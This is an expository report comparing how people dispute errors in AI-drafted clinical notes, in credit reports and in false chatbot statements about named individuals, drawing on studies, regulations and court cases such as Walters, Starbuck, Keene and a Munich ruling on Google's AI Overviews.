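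Fox and colleagues say that neither end of the range is the true rate. Doctors reviewed samples of the results without knowing the panel's decisions. They judged 32 of the 33 errors the panel had upheld to be genuine, but also all 13 of those it had rejected. Either the panel rejects many real errors, or doctors tend to agree when shown a possible mistake. If the panel does reject real errors, the true rate for these notes is higher than 31.3%.

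Tillinghast's newspaper study had a similar problem, because the number of errors depended on whether he believed the sources or the reporters. A hospital comparing two scribes would need to count errors by the same standard for both.

### Errors that a recording cannot reveal

The audit used the transcript as its ground truth, so it could detect notes that departed from the conversation but not notes that accurately repeated something false. No real patients took part, so there were no actual symptoms or medicines to check the notes against.

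In one simulated consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. The transcript shows that the entry was fabricated, but a real patient might have had the allergy. Doctors often give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so someone would need to ask the patient or check earlier records before correcting the note.

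Patients also leave things out. In the University of Edinburgh review that Medical Economics describes, researchers warned that people may avoid mentioning drug use, domestic violence or mental illness when software is recording them. The note will then match the transcript, but both will be incomplete. The review drew on 27 papers, and its discussion of risks relied largely on opinion pieces, so it does not show how often this happens.

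Other errors come from older notes. One of Bell's respondents had been sober for six years, but their record still listed them as a social drinker. If a scribe copied that statement and nobody mentioned alcohol during the visit, the recording would contain nothing to contradict it.

Because recordings are kept only briefly, a patient who reads a note two months after the visit can't use the recording to prove what she said. She and the clinician are then like the San Jose shopkeeper and the reporter, who remembered their interview differently, except that the clinician's account is already in the medical record.

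### How well the signing clinician checks the draft

Official guidance relies on the clinician to catch these errors. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of guidance on AI scribes, describes the clinician's verification as the central safeguard. Fox and colleagues explain that this check also matters legally in Great Britain, where the regulator does not treat a scribe that summarises a consultation as a medical device, provided that a clinician reviews the summary.

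Clinicians do find errors when asked to look for them. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports on a pilot at UC Davis in July and August 2024, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. They graded 356 of the drafts from their own visits, usually within a few hours:

| Problem in the draft | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 18.0% |
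| Contained something nobody had discussed | 11.5% |
| Included or misattributed something from the conversation by accident | 9.3% |
| Contained possible bias | 1.1% |

In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly said that a patient had diabetes. A less serious error was listing a spouse's anxiety medicine in the patient's record.

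Data from the scribe's vendor also show that physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes exactly as the scribe had drafted them. Leaving a note unchanged isn't necessarily careless, because the physicians found no problem in 68% of the drafts they graded. In an Australian trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, clinicians accepted 58% of drafts unchanged, but neither figure shows whether they had read those drafts.

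When clinicians edit AI-drafted notes, they often change facts that came from the patient. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a study of 200 visits, 30.3% of the drafts needed changes to the symptoms and 27.3% to the prescriptions. Clinicians make these corrections from memory unless they replay the recording.

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025), junior doctors read scripted visits aloud to two AI scribes and then checked 44 drafts. They found errors in 31 drafts, and most of the errors were omissions. Biro suggests that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to catch, since they can see a wrong statement on the page but have to remember what is missing. That could be difficult after a full morning of appointments.

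AI checkers have the same weakness. In tests that Fox and colleagues summarise, models could usually tell when a note contained added or altered facts, but performed close to chance when a fact was missing. The pianist's complaint suggests that patients might do better, because they have only one visit to remember and know why they came, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Physicians' attention also limits how well they check the notes. Robert Wachter, who chairs UCSF's department of medicine, doubts that he would read a fiftieth note carefully after 49 perfect ones. UCSF's system has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it.

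### Few clinicians report the errors they find

Hospitals can learn about an AI scribe's errors from clinicians' comments, but few clinicians send any. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed feedback from 470 physicians at a large hospital system who had used a scribe in 50,123 visits. Only 55 of the physicians wrote comments, which covered 467 visits (0.93%), and one physician wrote 151 of them. Their complaints included wrong doses, invented medical conditions and confusion between the patient and a carer.

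These physicians may have corrected many other errors without telling anyone. In the British survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of GPs who used scribes said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. The products and settings differ, but the gap is so large that a lack of complaints is little evidence of a scribe's accuracy. Volunteered complaints also undercounted errors in newspapers.

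### How AI notes compare with human notes

None of these studies shows whether AI scribes make more mistakes than clinicians writing unaided. *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (University of Washington, 2026) describes a direct comparison by the Veterans Health Administration. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

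The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. The largest difference was for a visit about back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and AI notes averaged 20.3, according to HealthDay (2026). Across the cases, AI notes lost the most points on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

The scores measure overall quality, so they don't show how many false statements each note contained. The clinicians were also working outside a normal clinic, so they may have been less rushed than usual. Nobody edited the AI drafts, although a clinician would normally edit a draft before it entered a patient's record.

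TechTarget reports that the scribes performed less consistently when speakers were not native English speakers. GPs in *Ambient scribe in general practice* likewise found that summaries tended to be worse when patients switched between languages. Scribes may therefore make more mistakes about the patients who are least likely to report them. To find out, researchers would have to measure how often scribes make mistakes and how often patients report them in the same group of patients.

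### Whether any hospital asks patients to check

Hospitals generally leave it to patients to report errors in AI-written notes. UChicago Medicine says patients who find errors can message their clinician, and UC Davis Health says patients can suggest corrections. Neither says it asks each patient whether the note is right.

The Cleveland Clinic comes a little closer to checking AI-written notes with patients, because it sends them home with a summary and instructions drafted by AI. A physician always reviews these first, according to *How 3 systems use AI notes to help patients* in Becker's Hospital Review. Patients could spot a mistake in the summary before going home, but its purpose is to help them remember what was said.

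Nobody knows how many errors patients would find in AI-written notes, or how many of their corrections clinicians would accept, because no trial has asked patients to check the notes, either before or after the clinician signs. The nearest evidence comes from an earlier project by Bell, which gave patients a tool for reporting problems in clinician-written notes. According to Freise and colleagues, patients and their caregivers raised safety concerns in about a quarter of the reports they submitted.

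MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* (2026) describes a complaint that a physician assistant posted on Reddit as a patient. It is a single anecdote from someone with the kind of training that helped Bell's respondents find mistakes.

Researchers running a trial would need to ask patients about their notes while the recordings still existed, so that staff could use them to settle disputes about what someone had said. UChicago Medicine often deletes recordings on the day of the visit, so it would probably have to keep each one until the patient had answered.

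### The right to request an amendment

The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) also gives American patients the right to ask a hospital or practice to amend their record. The provider can require a written request with a reason. It normally has 60 days to respond, and can take up to 30 more if it explains the delay.

The provider may refuse on any of these grounds:

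- The information is accurate and complete.
- Another provider created it, unless that provider is no longer available to change it.
- It isn't part of the records that the provider uses to make decisions about the patient.
- The patient has no right to inspect it, as with a therapist's separate psychotherapy notes.

The provider must explain a refusal in writing. The patient can then submit a statement of disagreement, and the provider can write a rebuttal. When the provider later discloses the disputed information, it must include this exchange or an accurate summary of it.

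If the provider agrees to the change, it must add the correction, or a link to it, to the record, though the original statement can stay. It must also make reasonable efforts to tell the people the patient names about the correction, along with anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it in a way that harms the patient.

The rule's weak point for patients is that the provider judges whether its own note is accurate. That makes sense when a patient disputes a diagnosis that the tests support. But when the pianist says that the hand hurt, the provider can refuse to change the note even though it has no better evidence than the pianist's word. The rule does not require the provider to keep the recording of the visit or listen to it, whereas a credit bureau must normally investigate when a consumer disputes an item.

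Copied errors are even harder to remove. A hospital that receives a faulty note written by another clinic can refuse to amend it and send the patient back to that clinic. By then, an AI summary may have repeated the error in a new note, which the patient would have to find and dispute separately.

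## Credit reports and the consumer's right to dispute them

An American who finds a mistake in her credit report can make the company that holds the report investigate for free, usually within a month. This right dates from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. A credit report lists a person's loans, card accounts, late payments and unpaid debts, and lenders use it to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. Three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, each hold files on more than 200 million people.

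In 2011, researchers working for the government helped 1,001 consumers read their credit reports. About 26% found something to dispute, and the bureaus changed the files of four in five of those who filed disputes. But a bureau usually checks a disputed entry by asking the lender that supplied it, so the party that may have made the mistake also judges the complaint.

### How a false entry gets into a file

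Roughly 30,000 lenders, collection agencies and other organisations send data to the credit bureaus. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, found that a credit bureau receives updates on more than 1.3 billion accounts in a typical month and has to match each one to a person by name, address, date of birth and Social Security number (CFPB, 2012). Some of these details are often missing. By one estimate, only 3% of court records include a Social Security number. A father and son who share a name and an address can end up with each other's debts on their credit reports.

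The bureaus screen incoming data for blank fields, duplicates and contradictions, such as a closed account with a new balance. They do not contact consumers to ask whether an account is theirs or a balance is correct. A false entry in the right format will pass this screening, and the person it describes may first see it when she requests her report.

### One dispute, step by step

Suppose Rosa Lindqvist, the invented shop owner, finds a missed card payment from March 2020 on her report and has a bank statement showing that she paid. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* lays down most of what happens next:

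1. Lindqvist writes to the bureau, explains the mistake and encloses a copy of the statement. The bureau has 30 days from receiving her letter, or up to 45 if she sends more relevant information during that time.
2. Within five business days, the bureau must notify the lender and include all the relevant information she has provided.
3. The lender investigates and reports back.
4. The bureau keeps, changes or deletes the entry. It must change or delete anything that proves inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify.
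5. Within five business days of finishing, the bureau sends her the result and a copy of the revised report. If she asks how it checked the entry, it has 15 days to tell her.
6. If the entry stays, she can add a short statement of her side. Later reports must mark the entry as disputed and include her statement or a summary of it.

The bureau can end its investigation early if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous, for example because the consumer hasn't given it enough information.

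The fourth step favours Lindqvist if the lender has lost its records, because the entry must then be deleted even though nobody has shown that it is false. HIPAA gives patients no such advantage when they dispute a medical note.

### What people found when they had help

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ran the largest independent test of this process. For its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), FTC researchers mailed invitations to 28,549 people chosen at random from the bureaus' files. They offered $25 to most people with above-average credit scores and $75 to those with below-average scores, who respond less often and tend to have more errors. Only 3.9% of those who could be reached took part, although their scores closely matched the national distribution. People who already suspected a mistake may have been more likely to join. About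 a quarter of the participants who answered a question about past disputes had disputed an entry before.

A researcher obtained each participant's three reports and went through them with the participant by phone. Some apparent errors turned out not to be errors, for instance when a participant had not recognised a company's name. If an error could affect the credit score, the researcher drafted a dispute letter for the participant to sign and post. At least eight weeks later, the researcher obtained the reports again. FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit scores, then recalculated each score with only the disputed entries changed, so that new loans or payments would not affect the comparison.

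| Outcome | Participants | Share of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one entry that could affect their score | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had every disputed entry changed in some way | 97 | 10% |
| Had a score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk category for car loans | 52 | 5% |

Of the 129 people whose scores changed, 120 saw an increase.

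Far fewer people file disputes on their own. In *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate* (PR Newswire), the bureaus' trade association cites a CFPB estimate that 1.3% to 3.9% of consumers do. That estimate probably covers a single year, whereas the FTC's participants read entries that had built up over many years, so the true gap is smaller than it looks.

A 2011 study funded by the same association suggests that help matters. Its participants read their reports with only written instructions, and they disputed potentially important information in 5.4% of reports, compared with 19.3% in the FTC study, where participants had help. The bureaus changed a smaller share of the disputed reports in the FTC study (70%, compared with 86%), but nearly three times as large a share of all reports examined (about 13%, compared with 5%). The industry study included too many people with high scores,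 which probably explains part of the difference.

Help may also have reduced the advantage of education. Less educated patients reported fewer mistakes in their medical notes, but the FTC found no such pattern with credit reports. Disputes changed the scores of 19% of participants with no more than a high-school education and 12% of those who had been to graduate school. Education made no significant difference after the FTC's economists adjusted for credit score and other characteristics.

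Participants mostly disputed entries that hurt them. Someone whose report leaves out an unpaid loan has no reason to mention it, so the study provides little evidence about errors in consumers' favour.

### What a changed entry proves

The FTC counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the entry. But a bureau may delete an accurate entry because the lender couldn't verify it, or keep a false one because the lender insisted it was correct. The researchers could not tell which deletions were made because someone had found a mistake.

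Some participants disputed the same item at more than one bureau, which gives a rough test of how reliable the answers were. The bureaus gave conflicting answers on 22.6% of the 199 items disputed at two bureaus and 30.5% of the 177 disputed at all three. In total, one bureau made a change and another refused on about 99 of 376 items. The underlying debt was the same, so at least one answer was probably wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the answers were right, because bureaus that ask the same lender can all repeat its mistake.

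### People whose disputes failed

A year later, the researchers tried to reach the 179 participants who still had a disputed entry on file, and interviewed 121 of them. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) found that 84 (69%) still thought at least one entry was wrong, while 37 (31%) now accepted that the file was right. Depending on what the other 58 people thought, the share of all 179 who accepted the file could be anywhere from 21% to 53%.

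Half of the 84 planned to give up. Their most common reason was that the matter was unimportant or didn't interest them, much as people in newspaper stories had told Maier that errors were too minor to report. Others had no time or little hope of success.

The law requires the bureau to send the result of a dispute, but 49 of the 121 people said they had received nothing, and another 16 could not remember. Some may have thrown the letter away as junk mail. About half of the 56 who remembered a reply said it gave no reason for leaving the entry unchanged.

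The changes that bureaus did make usually lasted. Of 202 people whose reports the researchers obtained again, only two had a deleted entry return. One man's $487 debt came back as $817, which cancelled a 31-point rise in his score. He still denied owing it but thought another dispute would be a waste of time.

### The lender checks its own records

Bureaus settle about 15% of disputed items themselves and send the rest to the organisation that supplied the data, according to F&I and Showroom's account of the CFPB's 2012 findings. The CFPB also found that the documents consumers enclosed might not be reaching the lender.

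The bureaus forward disputes through an electronic system called e-OSCAR. Lenders were already replying through it in 2004, according to an appendix to the FTC and Federal Reserve Board's *Fair Credit Reporting Act Dispute Process*. Cento Law, a firm that represents consumers, says the system reduces a dispute to short codes on a standard form. Lindqvist's letter and bank statement could therefore have reached her lender as little more than a code for a disputed payment history.

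Suppose the lender credited her payment to another customer. An employee who looks up her account will see a missed payment and confirm the entry. But the account would look the same if she had missed the payment, so looking it up cannot show which happened. The employee would need to use the bank statement to trace where the money went.

Looking up the account works better for some errors than for others. The CFPB lists all four of these causes:

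| How the entry went wrong | What the lender's records show | Would looking it up reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau put someone else's debt in her file | The other person's details | Yes, if the lender compares them carefully |
| The bureau has not received the latest update | The debt is paid | Yes |
| The lender credited her payment to someone else | A missed payment | No |
| A thief opened the account in her name | Her own details | No |

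Bureaus changed collection debts less often when participants disputed them as "not mine" than when they gave other reasons. By the FTC's figures, bureaus changed 209 of the 413 "not mine" debts (51%) and 58 of the 89 others (65%). The "not mine" group would include mix-ups and identity theft, as well as debts that people had forgotten.

Since the industry changed e-OSCAR in 2013, lenders can see the consumer's documents and must look at them before replying. The disputes in the FTC's study date from 2011, so they cannot show whether this helped. Complaints about the process continued, and the CFPB later described consumers as caught between the lenders and the bureaus, according to PaymentsJournal's *Credit Bureau Accuracy Disputes Trends*. Cento Law's *e-OSCAR* reports that the CFPB sued Experian in January 2025, alleging that it had failed to investigate disputes properly and to delete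 information it could not verify.

Since a 2018 amendment, the law has treated some veterans' medical debts differently. If a veteran proves that the Department of Veterans Affairs is liable for a medical bill, the bureau must delete the debt. The evidence comes from the department, and the debt collector does not have to agree to the deletion.

### Disputes against accurate debts

Consumers also dispute debts they really owe. Many do so by mistake. The CFPB gives the examples of people who wrongly remember paying a bill or who believe that paying off a debt in collection will erase it from their history.

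The FTC's follow-up gives some idea of how common such mistakes are. Its researchers reached 51 of the 78 people who had said that a loan or card account was not theirs, and 14 now recognised the account or thought it might be theirs. That is 27% of those interviewed. The FTC reports 18% because it also counts the people it never reached.

Other disputes may deliberately target accurate entries. Credit repair firms charge customers to get negative entries removed, and the rule on unverifiable entries gives them a reason to challenge true ones too. A firm that sends hundreds of disputes may win some only because a lender doesn't reply, and the customer's score can then improve whether or not the removed entries were true.

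It is hard to say how often this happens. The CFPB's 2012 paper describes a bolder fraud, in which a supposed credit repair company poses as a lender and reports invented loans that its customers repaid on time. This shows that some operators are willing to put false information into files, but not how many of the industry's disputes concern accurate debts. The FTC study can't be used to estimate that number either, because its participants had help from researchers who earned nothing from a deletion.

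Mass disputes would be a problem for honest consumers even if many were valid. Suppose 100 people each dispute an entry and 70 are right. Credit repair firms then add 300 disputes, of which 30 are valid. The share of valid disputes falls from 70% to 25%, but the number of false entries rises from 70 to 100. If a bureau threw away the firms' letters unread, it would save a lot of work but leave 30 people with false entries.

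### Chatbots and the surge in complaints

Consumers can also complain to the CFPB, which forwards most complaints to the company concerned. It received 1.6 million complaints in 2023, nearly 3.2 million in 2024 and more than 6.6 million in 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB received 6.6M consumer complaints in 2025* (2026). About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints, or 88%, concerned credit or consumer reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026).

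Errors in credit reports are unlikely to have quadrupled in two years, so most of the growth in complaints probably has another cause, such as complaints becoming easier to write. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that the CFPB has acknowledged that consumers use ChatGPT to draft them.

The companies' replies give little evidence of who was right. The CFPB (2026) forwarded 6.0 million complaints in 2025. Companies closed about 5.4 million of them, after confirming that they had a commercial relationship with the person named, with either some form of relief or an explanation, which may simply be a refusal.

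The CFPB was in trouble during the same period. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the bureau's acting director had issued a stop-work order, the administration was trying to dismiss nearly all its staff, and a backlog of 16,000 complaints had reportedly built up. In 2025 the CFPB dropped six enforcement matters involving credit reporting, monitoring or repair, according to Goodwin's *Credit Reporting*. That August it proposed supervising fewer companies in this market by raising the annual revenue threshold for supervision, which had been $7 million since 2012.

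The bureaus use software to reject batches of complaints that share phrases and sentences. This may stop some mass filings, but similar wording is weak evidence of abuse. The FTC publishes a sample dispute letter for anyone to copy, and its researchers used a similar letter in their study. Two strangers who ask the same chatbot for help may also send almost identical letters. A credit repair firm, however, can ask the chatbot to word every letter differently.

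## False AI statements about named people and the law on correcting them

A credit bureau keeps a file on each consumer, who can ask for a copy and dispute the entries. A chatbot such as ChatGPT has no comparable file. It writes an answer about a person when somebody asks, shows it only to whoever asked, and may give a different answer next time. The person described may never see any of these answers.

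Suppose a chatbot falsely says in 5% of its answers about Rosa Lindqvist, the invented shop owner, that she has a conviction for fraud. If she asks about herself ten times, she has a 60% chance of never seeing the claim. Out of every 1,000 customers who ask, about 50 will read that she is a criminal, and some will shop elsewhere without telling her why. She would also find it hard to check whether a correction had worked, because she would need 59 clean answers in a row to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 5%.

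In the United States, a person can sue for defamation over a false AI statement about them, and the result may depend on whether they had told the developer about it. Under European data-protection law, people have a right to get such statements corrected without proving that anyone was at fault.

### The journalist who checked

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, brought what appears to be the first defamation lawsuit over a chatbot's answer, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint that a gun-rights foundation had filed against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money, although he had nothing to do with the case.

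Riehl doubted ChatGPT's answer and checked it against the real complaint. *Walters v. OpenAI*, a commentary on the case, explains that he never published the accusation. He didn't need to ask Walters anything, because the answer was supposed to describe a document that he could read himself.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, after both sides had gathered evidence. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that she found a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT sometimes gives inaccurate information, and Riehl admitted that he had not believed the accusation.

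Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that the company knew its product could make things up, but he had no evidence that anyone there could have known this particular answer would probably be false. He had not asked OpenAI for a correction before he sued.

The ruling protects developers less than it may seem to, because it depended heavily on who the reader was. A customer who asks a chatbot about Lindqvist has no complaint to check the answer against, and may believe it.

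### Starbuck's letters to Google

Under American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice does not require ill will. A private person such as Lindqvist usually has to prove only negligence. Both tests depend partly on what the publisher knew, so a warning from the subject can matter.

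Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says he warned Google several times. He sued in October 2025, and on 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge, Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the case. At this stage she had to assume that his allegations were true and ask only whether he could possibly win. Her opinion gives this sequence of events, all of it alleged:

| Date | What Starbuck alleges |
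|---|---|
| December 2023 | Google's chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist. He complained on the social network X, and a Google employee contacted him the same day |
| February 2024 | He complained on X again. The employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned |
| 31 July and 12 August 2025 | He sent letters to Google, which its legal department received |
| 14 August to 17 October 2025 | Google's AI products made 22 false statements about him, including that he had faced accusations of rape and had shot a man in the leg |

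Google did not argue that the 22 statements were true. Starbuck is suing over the statements from 2025, made after Google had merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini. He mentions the earlier statements as evidence that Google knew of the problem. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) instead describes the suit as being about Bard.

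Both letters came before all 22 statements, and this order matters. A newspaper prints a story once, so a complaint usually arrives after publication, but a chatbot writes each answer afresh, and its developer may already have the subject's complaint when the next answer appears. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, suggested when the suit began that continuing to publish after such a warning might amount to actual malice.

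To show that a company acted with actual malice, the plaintiff must eventually prove that the people responsible for the statement did. At a newspaper, those people would be the reporter and editors, but nobody at Google reads a Gemini answer before a user does. A letter that identifies the false claim brings it to the attention of at least one employee, and Adams declined to assume that the legal department had no responsibility for policing Gemini's answers.

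But Adams had not seen the letters and did not know which false statements, if any, they mentioned. She held only that the letters might have identified the same 22 statements, and that the people responsible might have done nothing when they could have acted. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could fix the problem, but Adams knew of no binding precedent that required him to do so this early in a case.

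Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and to having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Adams would not rule out either admission before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that such admissions are red herrings because a chatbot's statements are not evidence of the facts. This is surely right, since the AI could have made up the number of users just as it can make up a crime.

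But Adams relied on that number to infer that someone other than Starbuck had received the 22 statements. Otherwise, Starbuck can point only to his children, his colleagues and two unnamed people who approached him in 2025. Unlike a person defamed by a newspaper, who can produce a copy and the circulation figures, he may need Google's own records.

Who prompted the answers also matters, because if only Starbuck or his lawyers saw a statement, it did not damage his reputation with anyone else. A Google spokesman responded to the suit by saying that a "creative enough" user can get a chatbot to say something misleading, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

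Surviving a motion to dismiss is weak evidence that a plaintiff will win. Walters also survived one in January 2024, according to a filing in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), but lost 16 months later. Starbuck will have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

### Keene and the apology

James Keene is suing Google in a federal court in Illinois over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Keene spent time in prison for a drug offence and helped the FBI by befriending a suspected serial killer there, a story that became the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint he filed on 14 October. He has not yet proved any of its allegations.

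Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence, and later that it was for murdering three women. The overviews may have confused him with the other man in his story, who is serving a life sentence. Keene says he complained on 27 and 31 May and again after 27 June, and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error by its AI.

Starbuck's letters show only that he called the statements about him false. If Keene can prove that Google apologised, he will have better evidence, because an apology would suggest that the company agreed with him. Keene says that on 15 June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, an overview repeated the claim about a life sentence.

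The apology would help Keene less with some of the newer statements. He also objects to overviews from July and September 2026 that called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He says he never sold guns and was never a kingpin. Telling Google in 2025 that he was not a murderer would not have informed it of either point. "Kingpin" is also partly a judgement about his importance as a dealer, which makes it harder to prove false than a claim about a life sentence.

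Google relies on its warnings to users. In January 2026 it argued in an Illinois case, apparently Keene's, that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews convey facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). The judge let part of Keene's case proceed in September because the parties disagreed about whether a warning had appeared.

A complaint alone does not show that a developer knew a statement was false. Guilty people deny accusations too, and American courts have long held that a publisher need not believe a denial. But when an AI fabricates an accusation, no person has made it. If an AI answer cites a criminal case against Starbuck, a Google employee can look for the case, and if there isn't one, Google does not have to choose between Starbuck's word and an accuser's.

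### The right to rectification in Europe

Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, known as the right to rectification. The organisation normally has one month to act, and up to two more if the request is complicated. The person does not have to prove negligence or malice, or show that anyone believed the false statement.

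A person who asks for a correction may have to supply some evidence. In *Deldits* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a refugee who wanted the Hungarian asylum register to record him as a man. The court held that an authority can ask for the evidence reasonably needed to show that an entry is wrong, but cannot insist on proof of surgery. An organisation that demands a document for every private fact could therefore breach the right to rectification.

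These rules are hard to apply to a language model because it has no separate entry for each person. In April 2024, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

noyb's second complaint involved a much more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes were fabricated, but the answer also contained his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. A stranger who knew those details might have taken them as a sign that the rest was true.

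noyb filed the complaint with Norway's data-protection authority in March 2025. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story about Holmen. noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust the model and pay a fine.

No regulator, including Norway's, appears to have published a decision on Holmen's complaint. One obstacle is deciding which regulator should handle it. Austria's regulator passed noyb's first complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, so noyb directed Holmen's complaint at OpenAI's American company to try to avoid another transfer. Article 16 gives Holmen a clear right to correction, but there is no ruling yet on what OpenAI must do to satisfy it.

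### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has gone further in a case about two related publishing companies in Munich, though not under the GDPR, which protects only natural persons. On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the publisher's name and the German word for a scam, which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It also linked the companies to other firms and said they lured customers into subscriptions.

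LG München I (2026), the city's regional court, sets out what happened when the companies objected:

1. On 2 February, their lawyers wrote to Google and sent a copy by email. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used.
2. On 10 February, a search produced an overview that was similar in its main points.
3. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.
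4. On 28 May, the court issued a preliminary injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's content, so it had to act only after learning of an obvious violation. It also said it did not know whether the companies were connected to the other firms. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement. None of the linked pages contained the supposed connection, and the first source was a law firm's warning about different businesses. Google could have discovered this by comparing its text with those pages, without contacting anyone.

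Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that an overview is complete enough for readers to accept as it stands, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Google's argument in Illinois has the same weakness, since it relies on users not believing answers that Google offers as a convenience.

The court's treatment of the evidence shows how a subject's private knowledge can decide a case. A company knows whether it has dealings with another firm, but outsiders would struggle to prove that it has none. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that no connection existed. Google could not counter it with anything specific, so the court treated the claim of a connection as false.

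Google had to show that damaging factual claims were true, such as the accusation that the publishers kept demanding payment from customers who had already paid. It could offer only reviews by unknown customers, which the court found insufficient. The publishers had to disprove a less damaging claim, that they worked with a particular debt-collection firm. Their sworn statement didn't mention that claim, so they lost on that point.

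By the time of the ruling, Google was showing a different overview, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. The court still issued the injunction because Google had given no binding promise and could not rule out the old text coming back.

*Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google announced an appeal in June. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* quotes Google's objection that the case is about "specific and narrow errors" and not how AI Overviews work in general. Connor noted for the broadcaster DW that the ruling was not yet final, and there appears to have been no decision on the appeal since.

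Other German courts have been more favourable to Google. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court rejected plastic surgeons' complaint about an AI overview because it was not false when read in full, though the court accepted that Google could be liable for a false one (PPC Land, *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*). SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) describes a Berlin trademark case, decided four days after the Munich one, in which the court treated overviews about perfumes as search results. Those overviews largely repeated the linked pages, so the Berlin and Munich decisions do not necessarily conflict.

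### What a developer can change

A developer that accepts a correction still has to stop its system repeating the error. It has five main options:

| Measure | How it works | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Block the name | The chatbot stops when the name comes up | Hides true information and affects people with the same name |
| Filter the output | Another program looks for the false claim and removes it | Misses rewordings and may remove true statements |
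| Change the retrieved sources | The search feature drops a page or adds a better one | Dropping a page hides anything true on it, and does nothing about claims that no page contains |
| Edit the model | The developer alters a few of the model's internal numbers | Related errors may remain, and unrelated answers may get worse |
| Retrain the model | The developer trains it further, or again from the start | Slow and expensive, and the new version may fabricate something else |

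Blocking a person's name is the quickest way to stop false AI statements about them. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the scandal. By late 2024, users had found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it had to write his name or a handful of others. The block kept ChatGPT from repeating the false claim, but also from identifying Hood as the whistleblower. It would also cut off answers that named anyone else called Brian Hood.

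A filter can be narrower, but it has to detect the meaning of a sentence, not just its words. To protect Lindqvist, it would have to catch "fraudster", "ran a scam" and their equivalents in other languages, but let through "Lindqvist has never committed fraud". The developer must also store the false accusation next to her name so that the filter can check for it.

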